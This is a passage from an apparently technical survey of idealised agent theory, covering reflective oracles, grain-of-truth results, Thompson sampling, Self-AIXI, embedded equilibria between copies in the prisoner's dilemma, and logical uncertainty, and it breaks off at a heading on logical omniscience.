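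Suppose instead that $M$ queries the oracle twice with the same question, returns 0 if both answers are 1, and returns 1 otherwise. It then returns 1 with probability $1 - a^2$. By the same reasoning this must equal 1/2, so $a = 1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.707. The oracle's probabilities can therefore be irrational even when the program and the threshold are simple.

### Why a consistent oracle exists

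The oracle has to be consistent for all programs at once, including programs that query it about one another in a circle. To prove that this is possible, Fallenstein and colleagues use two infinite tables. The first lists the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question, and the second lists the probability that each program returns 1. A program here includes the current contents of its memory, so it counts as a new program after each step of computation.

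A correction rule takes any pair of tables and produces new ones. In the new table of answers, a question gets 1 if the old probability for its program is above the threshold, 0 if it is below, and any number from 0 to 1 if the two are equal. The new table of programs looks one step ahead:

- A program that halts gets 1 or 0, according to its output.
- A program that takes an ordinary step gets the old entry of the program it turns into.
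- A program that tosses a coin or calls the oracle gets the average of the entries of its two possible successors, weighted by the probabilities of the coin or of the oracle's answers.

A pair of tables that the rule can leave unchanged describes a reflective oracle. Such a pair exists by an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem applies because the possible pairs of tables form a compact convex set, the corrections the rule allows for each pair form a non-empty convex set, and the rule's graph is closed.

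The program that does the opposite of what the oracle expects shows why gaps matter. A graph of the corrected value of $a$ against the old value stays at height 1 until the old value reaches 1/2, drops vertically to 0, and stays there. Correction leaves $a$ unchanged where the graph meets the diagonal, which is halfway down the drop. If the oracle had to give a definite answer at the threshold, the graph would have no vertical part and would never meet the diagonal, so correction would change every value of $a$.

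The proof also accounts for the oracle's freedom over programs that never halt. If a program loops, the rule requires only that every state in the loop have the same entry, which can be any number from 0 to 1.

### Finding an oracle in the limit

This proof doesn't show how to find the oracle. Leike and colleagues gave a search that converges on one, and Wyeth and colleagues extended it to programs with more than two possible outputs.

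The search puts all questions in a fixed order. A candidate at level $k$ assigns an answer probability to each of the first $k$ questions, in multiples of $2^{-k}$. To test the candidate, the search runs the programs in those questions for $k$ steps each. Whenever a program calls the oracle, the search uses the candidate's probabilities, reduced slightly to allow for rounding. A program that hasn't finished after $k$ steps, or that calls the oracle on a question outside the first $k$, counts as returning nothing. The search then adds up the probabilities of the outputs returned and checks the totals against the oracle's two rules.

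If the candidate passes, the search goes on to level $k+1$, where it adds one question and may change each earlier probability by at most $2^{-k-1}$. If no extension passes, it backs up and tries another candidate.

The search never runs out of candidates, because a reflective oracle exists and its probabilities, suitably rounded, pass at every level. Each level has only finitely many candidates, so the search can back up to it only finitely often. After the search backs up to level $k$ for the last time, the probabilities at that level can change by no more than $2^{-k-1} + 2^{-k-2} + \dots = 2^{-k}$. The answers therefore converge, so the oracle is limit-computable.

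However, no one can tell when the search has backed up for the last time. Consider a program that counts to a million and then returns 1. Below level one million, the program produces no output in the test, so the search may have set the oracle's answer to 0. Once the output appears, the candidate fails, and the search has to return to the level where it first set that answer.

### Why it cannot decide halting

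A reflective oracle cannot reliably be used to determine whether a program halts. Let $M$ be a machine that runs the program and returns 1 if it stops. If the program stops, the oracle must answer 1 when queried about $M$ at a threshold of 1/2. If it never stops, $M$ returns nothing, and the oracle may answer either way. An answer of 0 therefore proves that the program runs forever, but the oracle can answer 1 whether or not the program stops.

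Leike and colleagues show that no single program can decide halting with every reflective oracle. Suppose a program $H$ could, answering each case correctly with probability above 1/2. If $H$ is given a limit-computable reflective oracle $O$, then querying $O$ about whether $H$ returns 1 with probability above 1/2 decides halting correctly every time.

With a reliable halting test, a program can calculate any limit-computable number to a given precision. It computes successive approximations until the test shows that a search for another large change would never halt. A program could therefore calculate the probability that $O$ answers 1 to a question about that same program, and then return the opposite output. The program would use no randomness, so $O$ would have to answer with certainty, and a calculation accurate to within 1/3 would be enough to tell 0 from 1. The program would then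 make the answer false, so $H$ can't exist.

The proof depends on the oracle being limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues point out that a reflective oracle can assign any output to a program that never halts. Some oracle could therefore use these outputs to encode which programs halt, but by the argument above, that oracle would not be limit-computable.

### From one question to a Nash equilibrium

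Fallenstein and colleagues build an agent that chooses between two actions by asking a single question. Let $u(0)$ and $u(1)$ be the expected payoffs of the two actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with the rest of the world held fixed. The agent has a program $E$ that returns 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1) - u(0) + 1}{2}$$

The agent asks the oracle whether the probability that $E$ returns 1 is above 1/2, and takes action 1 if the oracle answers 1 and action 0 if it answers 0. For example, if action 0 is worth 0.8 and action 1 is worth 0.6, $E$ returns 1 with probability 0.4. The oracle therefore answers 0, and the agent takes action 0, which is the better action. If the actions are equally good, the probability is exactly 1/2 and either answer is right.

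$E$ computes the payoffs by running a model of the world, which may contain other agents of the same kind. This doesn't lead to a regress, because each of those agents queries the oracle only once and then halts.

In matching pennies, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and let action 1 be heads. If the mismatcher plays heads with probability $q$, heads is worth $q$ to the matcher and tails is worth $1 - q$, so the matcher's $E$ returns 1 with probability $q$. If $q$ were above 1/2, the oracle's answers would make the matcher always play heads. The mismatcher's best move would then be tails, so the oracle would make $q$ equal to 0. If $q$ were below 1/2, the matcher would always play tails, and $q$ would be 1. The only consistent value is therefore 1/2, and by the same argument the matcher also plays heads with probability 1/2. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers, since neither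 player's strategy includes a coin toss of its own.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, for any number of players, the agents play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle's answers to their questions are consistent.

Even with access to the oracle, these agents always defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because they compare their own actions while holding the opponent's move fixed. Two such agents get 1 point each, while two FairBots would get 2 each.

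### A class with a grain of truth

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) extends reflective oracles from single choices to learning. In its version of Solomonoff's predictor, the hypotheses are programs that can use the oracle, and the predictor is itself such a program. The forum post *single bit reflective oracles are enough* describes an earlier formalism that allowed questions about whole strings of output. Questions about single bits are enough because a program can represent a long sequence by taking the sequence so far as input and returning the next bit.

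The reflective predictor can model an environment that always outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. Legg used such an environment to show that no ordinary predictor succeeds everywhere. The reflective predictor's forecast converges to 1/2, which is correct because the environment must get the forecast from the oracle, and the oracle answers at random when the two bits are equally likely.

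Leike and colleagues used the same idea to solve the grain of truth problem, and Wyeth and colleagues worked it out for players' strategies. Their class consists of all strategies that a program can play using one fixed reflective oracle. It includes every computable strategy, since a program doesn't have to use the oracle. There are only countably many programs, so a prior can give each strategy a positive weight. The oracle also completes the strategies of programs that sometimes fail to halt. Otherwise the class would require a list of exactly the programs that always halt, which no algorithm can produce.

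To have a grain of truth, the class must contain a best response to an opponent drawn from the class. The first step is to show that the class contains the mixture of all its strategies, which represents such an opponent. A program can use bisection to estimate what each strategy would do without running it, and then average the estimates.

AIXI's simplicity weights are harder to use, because they add up to less than 1 and a program can approximate them only from below. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a program that writes out its own text, asks the oracle how probable its own completed strategy makes the history so far, and divides by the result. Call the completed strategy $\zeta$. For every strategy $\pi$ in the class, with weight $w(\pi)$, and every history of play $h$,

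$$\zeta(h) \ge w(\pi)\,\pi(h)$$

The log-loss bound needs nothing more than this inequality, so it holds for a player who forecasts with $\zeta$.

The next step is to find a best response to $\zeta$. A program can calculate the values of heads and tails to any precision, because distant rounds matter very little. With a discount factor of 0.9, less than 1% of the total weight lies beyond the next 44 rounds. But if the two values are exactly equal, no amount of precision will confirm it, and the program can never determine whether one move is better. It can instead query the oracle about an $E$ that uses these two values, and in a tie any answer is acceptable. The best response is therefore a program with access to the oracle, so it belongs to the class.

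A Bayesian usually has to be more powerful than anything in its hypothesis class. Here the player and its hypotheses get their extra power from the same oracle, so the player can be one of its own hypotheses.

### Known and unknown games

If the players know the game and repeat it forever, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to this class. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that Bayesian players who forecast each other with $\zeta$ end up playing almost as they would in an epsilon-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round come close to playing heads half the time. They randomise even though a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response, because that response may not be in the class, and the best response in the class randomises through the oracle.

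Leike and colleagues had claimed this result in 2016, in a paper whose main result was about players who don't know the game. According to Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier paper, Leike and colleagues suggested that reflective oracles would satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions but didn't construct the required class of strategies or give a proof. They also said that each player must know that the others are Bayesian, which is unnecessary.

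Such players can fail to reach an equilibrium even if they have a grain of truth. In an example from Leike and colleagues, the matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher always plays heads. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the matcher averages 2/3 and the mismatcher 1/3. Either could win every round by changing its strategy. But if each is 90% sure that any change will bring it a payoff of 0 forever, it expects at most 0.1 per round from changing. Neither player changes, so neither discovers that it is wrong.

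Thompson sampling, a method that dates from 1933, avoids this trap. The player draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts for a number of rounds as if it were certainly true, and then draws again. In the example, about one draw in ten selects a hypothesis without the permanent punishment. The player then tries another strategy, and its first win refutes the belief that had kept it from doing so.

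The player has to follow each hypothesis long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted future. With a discount factor of 0.9, covering all but 1% takes 44 rounds. The allowed remainder shrinks as the game goes on, so the player has to follow each hypothesis for longer.

Leike and colleagues prove that players converge to equilibrium in any computable game if they all use Thompson sampling over the environments that programs can compute with a shared oracle. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that a given player is within $\varepsilon$ of its best response approaches 1. The players don't have to know the rules, or even that other players exist. If the oracle is limit-computable, their strategies are too.

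This guarantee covers only situations that actually arise, so a player may respond badly to moves that its opponents never make. It also compares a player with the best it could do from its present position. If the permanent punishment in the example were real, a player using Thompson sampling would eventually trigger it and do worse than a cautious Bayesian player. It would still count as optimal, because every strategy would earn 0 from then on.

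For Thompson sampling, Wyeth and colleagues also require the prior's weights to add up to 1 and to be ones that a program with the oracle can estimate to any precision. If the weights add up to less than 1, a draw may produce no hypothesis, and it is unclear whether the oracle could fix this.

### How the class escapes the impossibility results

Of Nachbar's four conditions, the reflective class violates purity, because some randomising strategies in it have no deterministic counterpart that keeps to their moves.

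Wyeth and colleagues give an example of such a strategy, which uses an ordered list of all programs. In round $t$, it asks the oracle whether program $t$ is more likely to play heads or tails after the current history, and plays the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is program $n$ for some $n$, and in round $n$ the example strategy is certain to play the other side of the coin. So every deterministic strategy in the class makes at least one move that the example strategy would never make.

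The example strategy is also on the list. When its own number comes up, it queries the oracle about which side it is more likely to play and then plays the other, so it must play heads with probability 1/2 in that round.

Nachbar's argument fails for the reflective class because the class contains the evil twins used in the argument, but does not always contain the deterministic strategies they are meant to defeat.

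Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply either, because programs compute the payoffs and the oracle can adjust the forecasts to those payoffs. A player's mixture includes programs that never halt, and the oracle assigns outputs to them. With the right assignments, an oracle can make a forecast exactly equal to the value at which the player is indifferent, such as 201/401 in the game with the 1.01 payoff.

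This is a legitimate way around the theorem, since its assumptions don't hold. But the equilibrium then depends on a finely adjusted quantity that no player chose.

### All players must share one oracle

Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and get 2 points each if both choose heads, 1 point each if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. Both are agents of the kind that Fallenstein and colleagues describe. There are three consistent ways for the oracle to answer their questions:

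| Oracle's answers | Average payoff to each player |
|---|---|
| Always heads | 2 |
| Always tails | 1 |
| Heads with probability 1/3, independently for each player | 2/3 |

The players' programs are the same in all three cases, so the oracle determines which equilibrium they play. Fallenstein and colleagues prove this in general by showing that every Nash equilibrium of a game has a reflective oracle that produces it. Two players who reason perfectly can therefore get 2/3 of a point each instead of 2, solely because of the oracle they use.

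If one player's oracle returns heads and the other's returns tails, both players get nothing. Each oracle is right about what the opponent's program would do with that oracle, but the opponent is using a different one. In a repeated game, a player might still learn to predict such an opponent. But this isn't guaranteed, because for any strategy there is some reflective oracle that allows a program to play it. The opponent's strategy may therefore lie outside the player's class, leaving the player without a grain of truth.

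Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and say it is hard to justify. They find it more plausible when an agent predicts its own behaviour, since only one agent is involved, and speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The opponent doesn't have to use the oracle, because any ordinary computable strategy is in the class whichever oracle the player has.

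MIRI objected that equilibrium analysis assumes players know about each other without explaining how they came to know it. The convergence theorems partly answer this objection, because the players start with a prior over a very large class of programs and learn from each other's moves which program they face. But the players must already agree on the oracle, which determines how programs that refer to one another behave.

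### Players with limited time

Leike and colleagues suggest that the limit-computability of their class might lead to practical methods. But convergence in the limit guarantees nothing for the two programs with a million steps each. At level $k$ the search runs programs for only $k$ steps, so its answers need not match what a million-step opponent does until it reaches level one million. Level $k$ has $(2^k + 1)^k$ candidates, or about 39 million at level 5. The search may not have to try them all, but the proof gives no limit on how many it will try. Players who stop the search at different points may also use different approximations, which brings back the problem of unshared oracles.

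A finite set of questions is easier to handle. Suppose there are $n$ questions, and each question's program calls the oracle at most $B$ times per run, asking only questions from this set. Fallenstein and colleagues turn these questions into a game with $n(2B+1)$ players, each with two actions. In any Nash equilibrium, the probabilities with which $n$ of the players choose action 1 are consistent answers for the oracle.

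For the program that asks about itself twice, $n = 1$ and $B = 2$, so the game has five players. The main player chooses action 1 with the oracle's probability $a$. Two players copy the main player, and their moves serve as the two independent answers. Each copier has a partner that plays a variant of matching pennies against it, with payoffs that make the copier's probability equal $a$ in every equilibrium. The main player gets 1/2 for choosing action 0. For choosing action 1, it gets what the program would return if the copiers' moves were the oracle's answers, which is $1 - a^2$ on average. It is indifferent when $a$ is about 0.707, as before.

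Any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria can therefore answer a finite set of questions. But computer scientists proved in the mid-2000s that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but no known algorithm that is fast in every case. The result holds even for approximate equilibria, if the error has to be small, and for two-player games with many actions. Computing the oracle's answers is at least as hard, because its answers about a group of agents are an equilibrium of the game they are playing. Matching pennies is an easy case, since linear programming quickly solves any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

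Reflective AIXI's hypotheses include programs that run for any length of time, so it is not a time-bounded agent. The forum post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes an oracle that answers questions only about programs that finish quickly, though these programs can still consult it. This oracle is computable, and according to the post it could probably support a reflective version of AIXItl, though the post does not construct one.

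However, the argument about halting applies here too. A program with enough time to calculate the oracle's probabilities could work out the oracle's answer to a question about the program's own output and return the opposite, without any randomness, making the oracle's answer false. A computable oracle can therefore be right only about programs that don't have time to calculate its answers. The agents can be equal in size, but each relies on a calculation larger than any of them could carry out.

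Relying on a reflective oracle is a serious limitation for bounded agents, which have to do their own computing. Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledged when they presented reflective AIXI that the real world contains no reflective oracles, and concluded that real systems will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict one another.

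## Agents that predict their own actions

The Bayesian players described so far predict their opponents' moves but plan their own. An agent could instead predict its own future actions too. This saves most of the planning and can also change how the agent behaves towards a copy of itself.

### Self-AIXI

Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It has two Bayesian mixtures. The first, $\xi$, is a mixture of environments and forecasts the observation and reward that will follow an action. The second, $\zeta$, is a mixture of policies (rules for choosing actions from the history) and forecasts the agent's own actions. After a history $h$, Self-AIXI takes the action

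$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\; Q_{\xi^\zeta}(h, a)$$

where $Q_{\xi^\zeta}(h,a)$ is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI's formula has a maximum for every future step, but this one has only one.

An agent that looks only one step ahead can still learn to plan over long horizons. As $\zeta$ learns that the agent always picks the best next action, its forecasts include one step of planning. Choosing the best action given those forecasts amounts to two steps of planning, and the effective horizon keeps growing as $\zeta$ learns. Catt and colleagues showed that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI under further assumptions. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) adds that the agent must still explore enough to gather the right data.

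One of these assumptions is that the policies in $\zeta$ include Self-AIXI's own (a grain of truth about the agent itself). Catt and colleagues did not construct a class of policies with this property, but Wyeth and colleagues later did, using a reflective oracle.

Another assumption concerns actions that the agent rarely takes. The agent may expect less reward from its predicted behaviour than from the best possible behaviour. The assumption limits how much larger this shortfall can be after an arbitrary action than after the actions the agent predicts for itself. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shortfall can be at most about 11% larger on average. Wyeth (2025) objects in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that this essentially assumes the conclusion, and describes a problem called "sink or swim" in which the assumption fails.

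An agent on an island can stay there, which is worth 0.5, or jump into the sea. In the water it can swim to a better island, worth 1, or sink, worth 0. The best plan is to jump and swim. But if $\zeta$ assigns only a 40% probability to the agent swimming once it has jumped, Self-AIXI values jumping at 0.4 and stays. If it did jump, it would swim, because swimming would then be its best next action. Since it never jumps, it never produces the evidence that would correct $\zeta$.

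An agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead still has this problem on longer tasks. Suppose the crossing takes ten strokes, the agent drowns if it misses one, and $\zeta$ gives each stroke a probability of 0.8. An agent that plans eight steps ahead plans the jump and seven strokes, and relies on the forecast for the other three. It values jumping at $0.8^3 = 0.512$ and jumps. An agent that plans seven steps ahead values jumping at about 0.41 and stays. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google, shows that universal mixtures violate the assumption about rare actions. It also gives a counterexample in which planners with a fixed horizon, including Self-AIXI, fail to converge to a best response.

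Their remedy is to lengthen the horizon without limit as time passes. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) instead proposes that Self-AIXI take a random action with a small probability $\tau$, and adapts a convergence proof to this version. With $\tau = 0.1$, the agent on the island jumps by chance one time in twenty and then usually swims, so $\zeta$ can learn that the agent swims after jumping. But one jump in twenty ends in drowning, because the agent also takes random actions in the water.

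Wyeth tried to prove that an agent is nearly optimal if it is confident enough that it will keep choosing its actions in the same way. He has since marked the proof as broken because the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't take. He also doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

### From environments to universes

Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself are separate from its beliefs about the world. Its actions change only the weights in $\zeta$, and its observations and rewards change only those in $\xi$. Hutter had earlier suggested treating an agent's actions as random variables in a single universal distribution. Wyeth and Hutter developed this into joint AIXI, which predicts the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards with one mixture. But this mixture, like AIXI's, does not cover the agent's own behaviour. Joint AIXI can therefore fail to learn some sequences, though according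 to Wyeth nobody knows whether its own choices ever produce such a sequence.

Meulemans and colleagues also use a single mixture, but over a class that is meant to include the agent. They call each hypothesis a universe. A universe $\lambda$ combines a policy $\pi$ for the agent with an environment $\nu$, which may contain other agents, and it gives a probability to every sequence of actions and percepts (observations and rewards). The mixture is $\rho = \sum_\lambda w(\lambda)\,\lambda$. After the agent takes action $a$, it updates its weights with Bayes' rule:

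$$w(\lambda \mid h a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}$$

The agent updates the weights again in the same way when the next percept arrives. Each weight applies to a whole universe, which includes both the agent and its environment, so an action can change the agent's beliefs about its environment as well as about itself.

An embedded best response is a policy that maximises expected reward when the agent forecasts each percept with $\rho(e \mid ha)$, the probability of percept $e$ given history $h$ and action $a$. $\rho$ must give every finite history a positive probability, a condition Meulemans and colleagues call a grain of uncertainty. Otherwise the agent would have no forecast for actions it was certain not to take.

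Predicting one's own actions is useful even without other agents. Wyeth's example is a robot cleaning up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to these rooms, because it plans its future actions and assumes that it will carry them out. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it malfunctions in these rooms and stay away.

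### How similar two agents are

Suppose the agent's beliefs about its policy are independent of its beliefs about the environment, so that $w(\lambda) = w(\pi)\,w(\nu)$ for every universe. Meulemans and colleagues prove that it then behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. Any difference in behaviour therefore comes from coupled beliefs, which do not satisfy this equation. They measure the coupling in a universe by

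$$S(\lambda) = \log_2 \frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

Under a simplicity prior, $S$ is roughly the number of bits saved by describing the agent and its environment together. Suppose the agent's program takes 1,000 bits and its opponent runs the same program. Describing the two separately takes 2,000 bits. Describing one and adding a 20-bit instruction to run it again takes 1,020, so $S$ is about 980 bits. If two different programs share a long subroutine, $S$ is smaller but still positive. Meulemans and colleagues prove that Solomonoff's prior is always coupled.

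They call $S$ the degree of functional similarity, but note that a prior could also couple policies to environments for reasons unrelated to similarity. They present the theory as an idealised model of AI agents based on foundation models, which predict actions and observations together. They give AIs built from the same base model as an example of similar agents.

The same reduction applies to the log-loss bound. In the example, the coupled prior limits the excess loss to 1,020 bits and the uncoupled one to 2,000. These are only upper limits, though, and Meulemans and colleagues give cases where a strongly coupled prior makes exactly the same predictions as its uncoupled counterpart. Coupling never makes predictions worse on average under the agent's own prior. That is reassuring only if the prior describes the world reasonably well, since coupling can slow learning when agents are less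 alike than the prior implies.

### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

Cooperation can be the better choice for two copies of one program if each believes that the other may share its policy. Meulemans and colleagues analyse a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the players are copies but don't know it. The players care only about the current round and break ties in the same fixed way, so their moves always match. Each player initially assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other using the same policy as its own, and $1-\alpha$ to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior over deterministic policies.

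Let $m$ be the probability that a policy drawn from this prior would have made the moves seen so far. If the players share a policy, the history has probability $m$. If their policies are independent draws, it has probability $m^2$. The probability that they are copies is therefore

$$q = \frac{\alpha m}{\alpha m + (1-\alpha)m^2} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)m}$$

Let $r$ be the probability that a policy consistent with the history cooperates next. If the agent cooperates, it expects the other to cooperate with probability $q + (1-q)r$. If it defects, it expects this with probability $(1-q)r$. With the payoffs used earlier, the expected values are

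$$\text{cooperate: } 2q + 2(1-q)r \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } 1 + 2(1-q)r$$

Cooperating is therefore better exactly when $q$ is above 1/2.

For example, let $\alpha$ be 0.2. Suppose the prior over policies puts probability 0.1 on those that defect as long as the other player does. Half of the remaining probability is on policies that first cooperate in round 1, a quarter on those that first cooperate in round 2, an eighth on those that first cooperate in round 3, and so on. The probability $m$ starts at 1 and falls to 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125 after one, two and three rounds of mutual defection.

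| Round | Probability that the other is a copy | Expected payoff from cooperating | Expected payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.12 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.19 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 1.26 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 1.32 | 1.24 |

The players defect for three rounds and cooperate from the fourth on. If an opponent always defected, the agent would cooperate once, see that the moves differed, and conclude that the opponent was not a copy. It would then defect forever, so it would lose one point from the mistake.

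With a lower $\alpha$, the copies may never cooperate. In this example, $m$ never falls below 0.1 during mutual defection, so $\alpha$ has to be above $0.1/1.1$, or about 0.09, for them to cooperate. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the probability $q$ stays below 0.35, and the copies defect forever.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favours a large $\alpha$, because a universe with two identical agents has about half the description length of one with two different agents. This argument is weaker than it looks, because $\alpha$ is the total weight of all universes with copies, and there are far more universes with two different programs. The balance depends mainly on the length of the instructions that combine the programs. If "run this program twice" took 20 bits more than "run these two programs", $\alpha$ would be around one in a million. The copies would then defect forever unless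 the prior gave similarly little weight to persistent defection. The halved description length matters more once both players have made the same complicated series of moves, because $m$ is then very small.

### Evidence and causes

A causal decision theorist would object that the agent's move can't affect the other player's, since they move at the same time. Cooperating may be evidence that the opponent will cooperate, but it doesn't make the opponent more likely to do so. On the causal view, the agent should therefore use the same forecast of the opponent's move for both of its options. In round 4 of the example, that forecast is about a 26% chance of cooperation. Cooperating is then worth 0.53 and defecting 1.53, so defecting has its usual one-point advantage.

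The reply is that if the players are copies, one can't defect while the other cooperates, yet the causal calculation includes that outcome. Meulemans and colleagues describe their agent as acting as if its choice decided which universe it lives in. In a deterministic universe both moves are already fixed, and the agent's choice rules out every universe in which it would have chosen differently. They also cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who constructed cases in which causal reasoning leads to inconsistent choices over time. Their practical reason for using evidential reasoning is that current prediction models estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily be made to calculate the effects of an intervention.

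Two evidential agents that recognise each other as copies get 2 points each by cooperating, while two causal agents defect and get 1 each. A causal theorist can answer that either cooperator would have got 3 by defecting alone, so the result doesn't settle the dispute. The evidential reply is that exact copies can't defect alone. This is convincing for exact copies but less so for agents that merely tend to act alike, because one of them could defect while the other cooperated.

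A player can also cooperate without evidential reasoning. Meulemans and colleagues describe an ordinary Bayesian agent that considers it possible that its opponent copies its current move. With the right prior, this agent learns to cooperate because it falsely believes that its cooperation causes the opponent's.

Wyeth found something similar when he combined Self-AIXI with a reflective oracle. His agent, self-reflective AIXI, uses a joint mixture over actions and percepts, whereas Self-AIXI uses two separate ones. He found that each arrangement gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it, and concludes that the difference is little more than an initial bias, which experience can correct. However, experience may not correct the bias for actions the agent never takes, and the decision in the prisoner's dilemma depends on comparing the action the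 agent will take with one it won't.

### Two kinds of embedded equilibrium

Meulemans and colleagues define new equilibria to describe where such agents end up. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each player has a policy $\pi^i$ and a mixture over universes $\rho^i$ that meet two conditions:

- $\pi^i$ is an embedded best response to $\rho^i$.
- $\rho^i$ gives every course of play the probability that the players' actual policies give it.

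In the $\varepsilon$ version, the best response must still be exact, but the probabilities in the second condition can differ by up to $\varepsilon$ for any event.

Their main convergence theorem concerns infinitely repeated games in which the players see every move and know their own payoffs. The theorem assumes that each player plays an embedded best response and that its mixture has a grain of uncertainty and a grain of truth. The grain of truth must now cover the player's own policy as well as the others'. Under these assumptions, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a time after which, with probability above $1 - \varepsilon$, the players are in an $\varepsilon$-subjective embedded equilibrium of the rest of the game. If the players' beliefs are uncoupled, the theorem reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's result about Nash equilibrium.

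Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma can be a subjective embedded equilibrium. Suppose each player's beliefs are the limit of a sequence that gives mutual cooperation probability 0.99 and mutual defection 0.01, then 0.999 and 0.001, and so on. Throughout the sequence, a player considering defection is certain that the other would defect too, so it expects a payoff of 1 from defecting and 2 from cooperating. But if the remaining probability were on the player defecting while the other cooperates, it would expect 3 from defecting, and cooperation would not be an equilibrium. Both sequences have the same limit, in which cooperation is certain, so no one can tell from observed play which one is right.

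In an embedded equilibrium, the players share a probability distribution over universes instead of holding these private beliefs. They know each other's policies and use the distribution to work out what would follow from an action that none of them takes. The distribution encodes known relations between the players, such as genetic kinship or the fact that one program plays both sides. Each player's policy must be an embedded best response under this distribution. Mutual cooperation between copies is then an embedded equilibrium, though not a Nash equilibrium.

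Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for some shared distribution, and every embedded equilibrium is a subjective equilibrium, but neither converse holds. To prove convergence to an $\varepsilon$-embedded equilibrium, Meulemans and colleagues also require all players to have the same mixture $\rho$.

These results are much less informative about games whose rules the players have to learn. In those games, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs, because a false fear may again stop a player from trying anything else. The same is true of subjective Nash equilibria.

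### The reflective universal inductor

All of this depends on a class of universes with a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues construct such a class in two ways. One extends reflective oracles from environments to universes, and the other uses a new device, the reflective universal inductor.

A reflective oracle answers questions about any program that can consult it. The inductor answers questions about a single mixture $\rho$ of all the programs that can consult the inductor. Each question specifies a string $x$, a next bit $b$ and a threshold $p$, and asks whether

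$$\rho(b \mid x) > p$$

One of these programs may describe a universe whose inhabitants forecast with $\rho$, so $\rho$ contains hypotheses about agents that use $\rho$. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent inductor exists.

The inductor handles programs that never finish better than a reflective oracle does. A reflective oracle can assign their missing probability to either output, which adds arbitrary amounts to a universal mixture. The inductor leaves this probability out, as Solomonoff's predictor does. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that this matters little for prediction, because the convergence and loss results also hold with reflective oracles when the environment is computable.

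Unlike agents that share a reflective oracle, which can have different priors, all agents that use the inductor must have the same prior, because its answers are about a mixture with one particular set of weights. This restriction matters little for games between copies, since the theorem about embedded equilibria already assumes a common mixture.

The inductor also limits how many queries a program can make. Before writing each bit of output, the program has to compute a maximum number of queries without consulting the inductor, and then stay within it. This rules out optimal planning over an infinite horizon. An agent with a reflective oracle can compare two moves with a single query. An agent with the inductor has to estimate the value of each move from forecasts of single bits, and no fixed number of forecasts is enough to separate values that may be arbitrarily close. It can therefore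 plan only a finite number of steps ahead, to a limited precision. It can still increase its horizon and precision over time, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents that do this without limit come as close as desired to best responses to their own beliefs.

### Computing limits

Both the reflective oracle and the inductor assume computing power that no program has. Limiting the number of questions put to the inductor does not limit computing time, because each answer depends on every program in the mixture. The exact best responses in the convergence theorems require planning over an infinite horizon, and the similarity measure relies on shortest descriptions, which are uncomputable.

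Wyeth sets computing limits aside and asks how an unbounded embedded agent should act. He thinks some problems, such as radiation damage, have little to do with limited computation. But he acknowledges that this approach could produce a "theory of nothing", because every agent inside a computationally bounded universe is bounded too. He no longer expects the theory of AIXI to deal directly with bounded rationality, since an agent with AIXI's computing power would have no use for a calculator or a scratchpad.

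Updating on one's own actions does not in itself need unlimited computation. In the prisoner's dilemma example, the calculation takes a few steps per round, and the resulting policy, "defect three times, then cooperate", is simple enough to be in the players' own class. The grain of truth therefore holds without an oracle. This works because a short rule happens to reproduce the agent's behaviour. If a player's choice takes a million steps of computation with no shortcut, the player still can't simulate a universe that contains it before it has to move.

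## Beliefs about computations too long to run

A matcher that has the mismatcher's source code but no time to run it is uncertain about a fact that follows from what it already knows. This is called logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes it from ordinary uncertainty using the example of a computer whose program is known. No amount of thinking will reveal the output if the input depends on an unseen coin toss, but thinking is enough if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even.

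The matcher could use a probability for the sentence "this program plays heads". But standard probability theory allows only 0 or 1 for such a sentence, and Demski and Garrabrant list combining logic with probability among the main open problems about embedded agents.

### Logical omniscience and Dutch books

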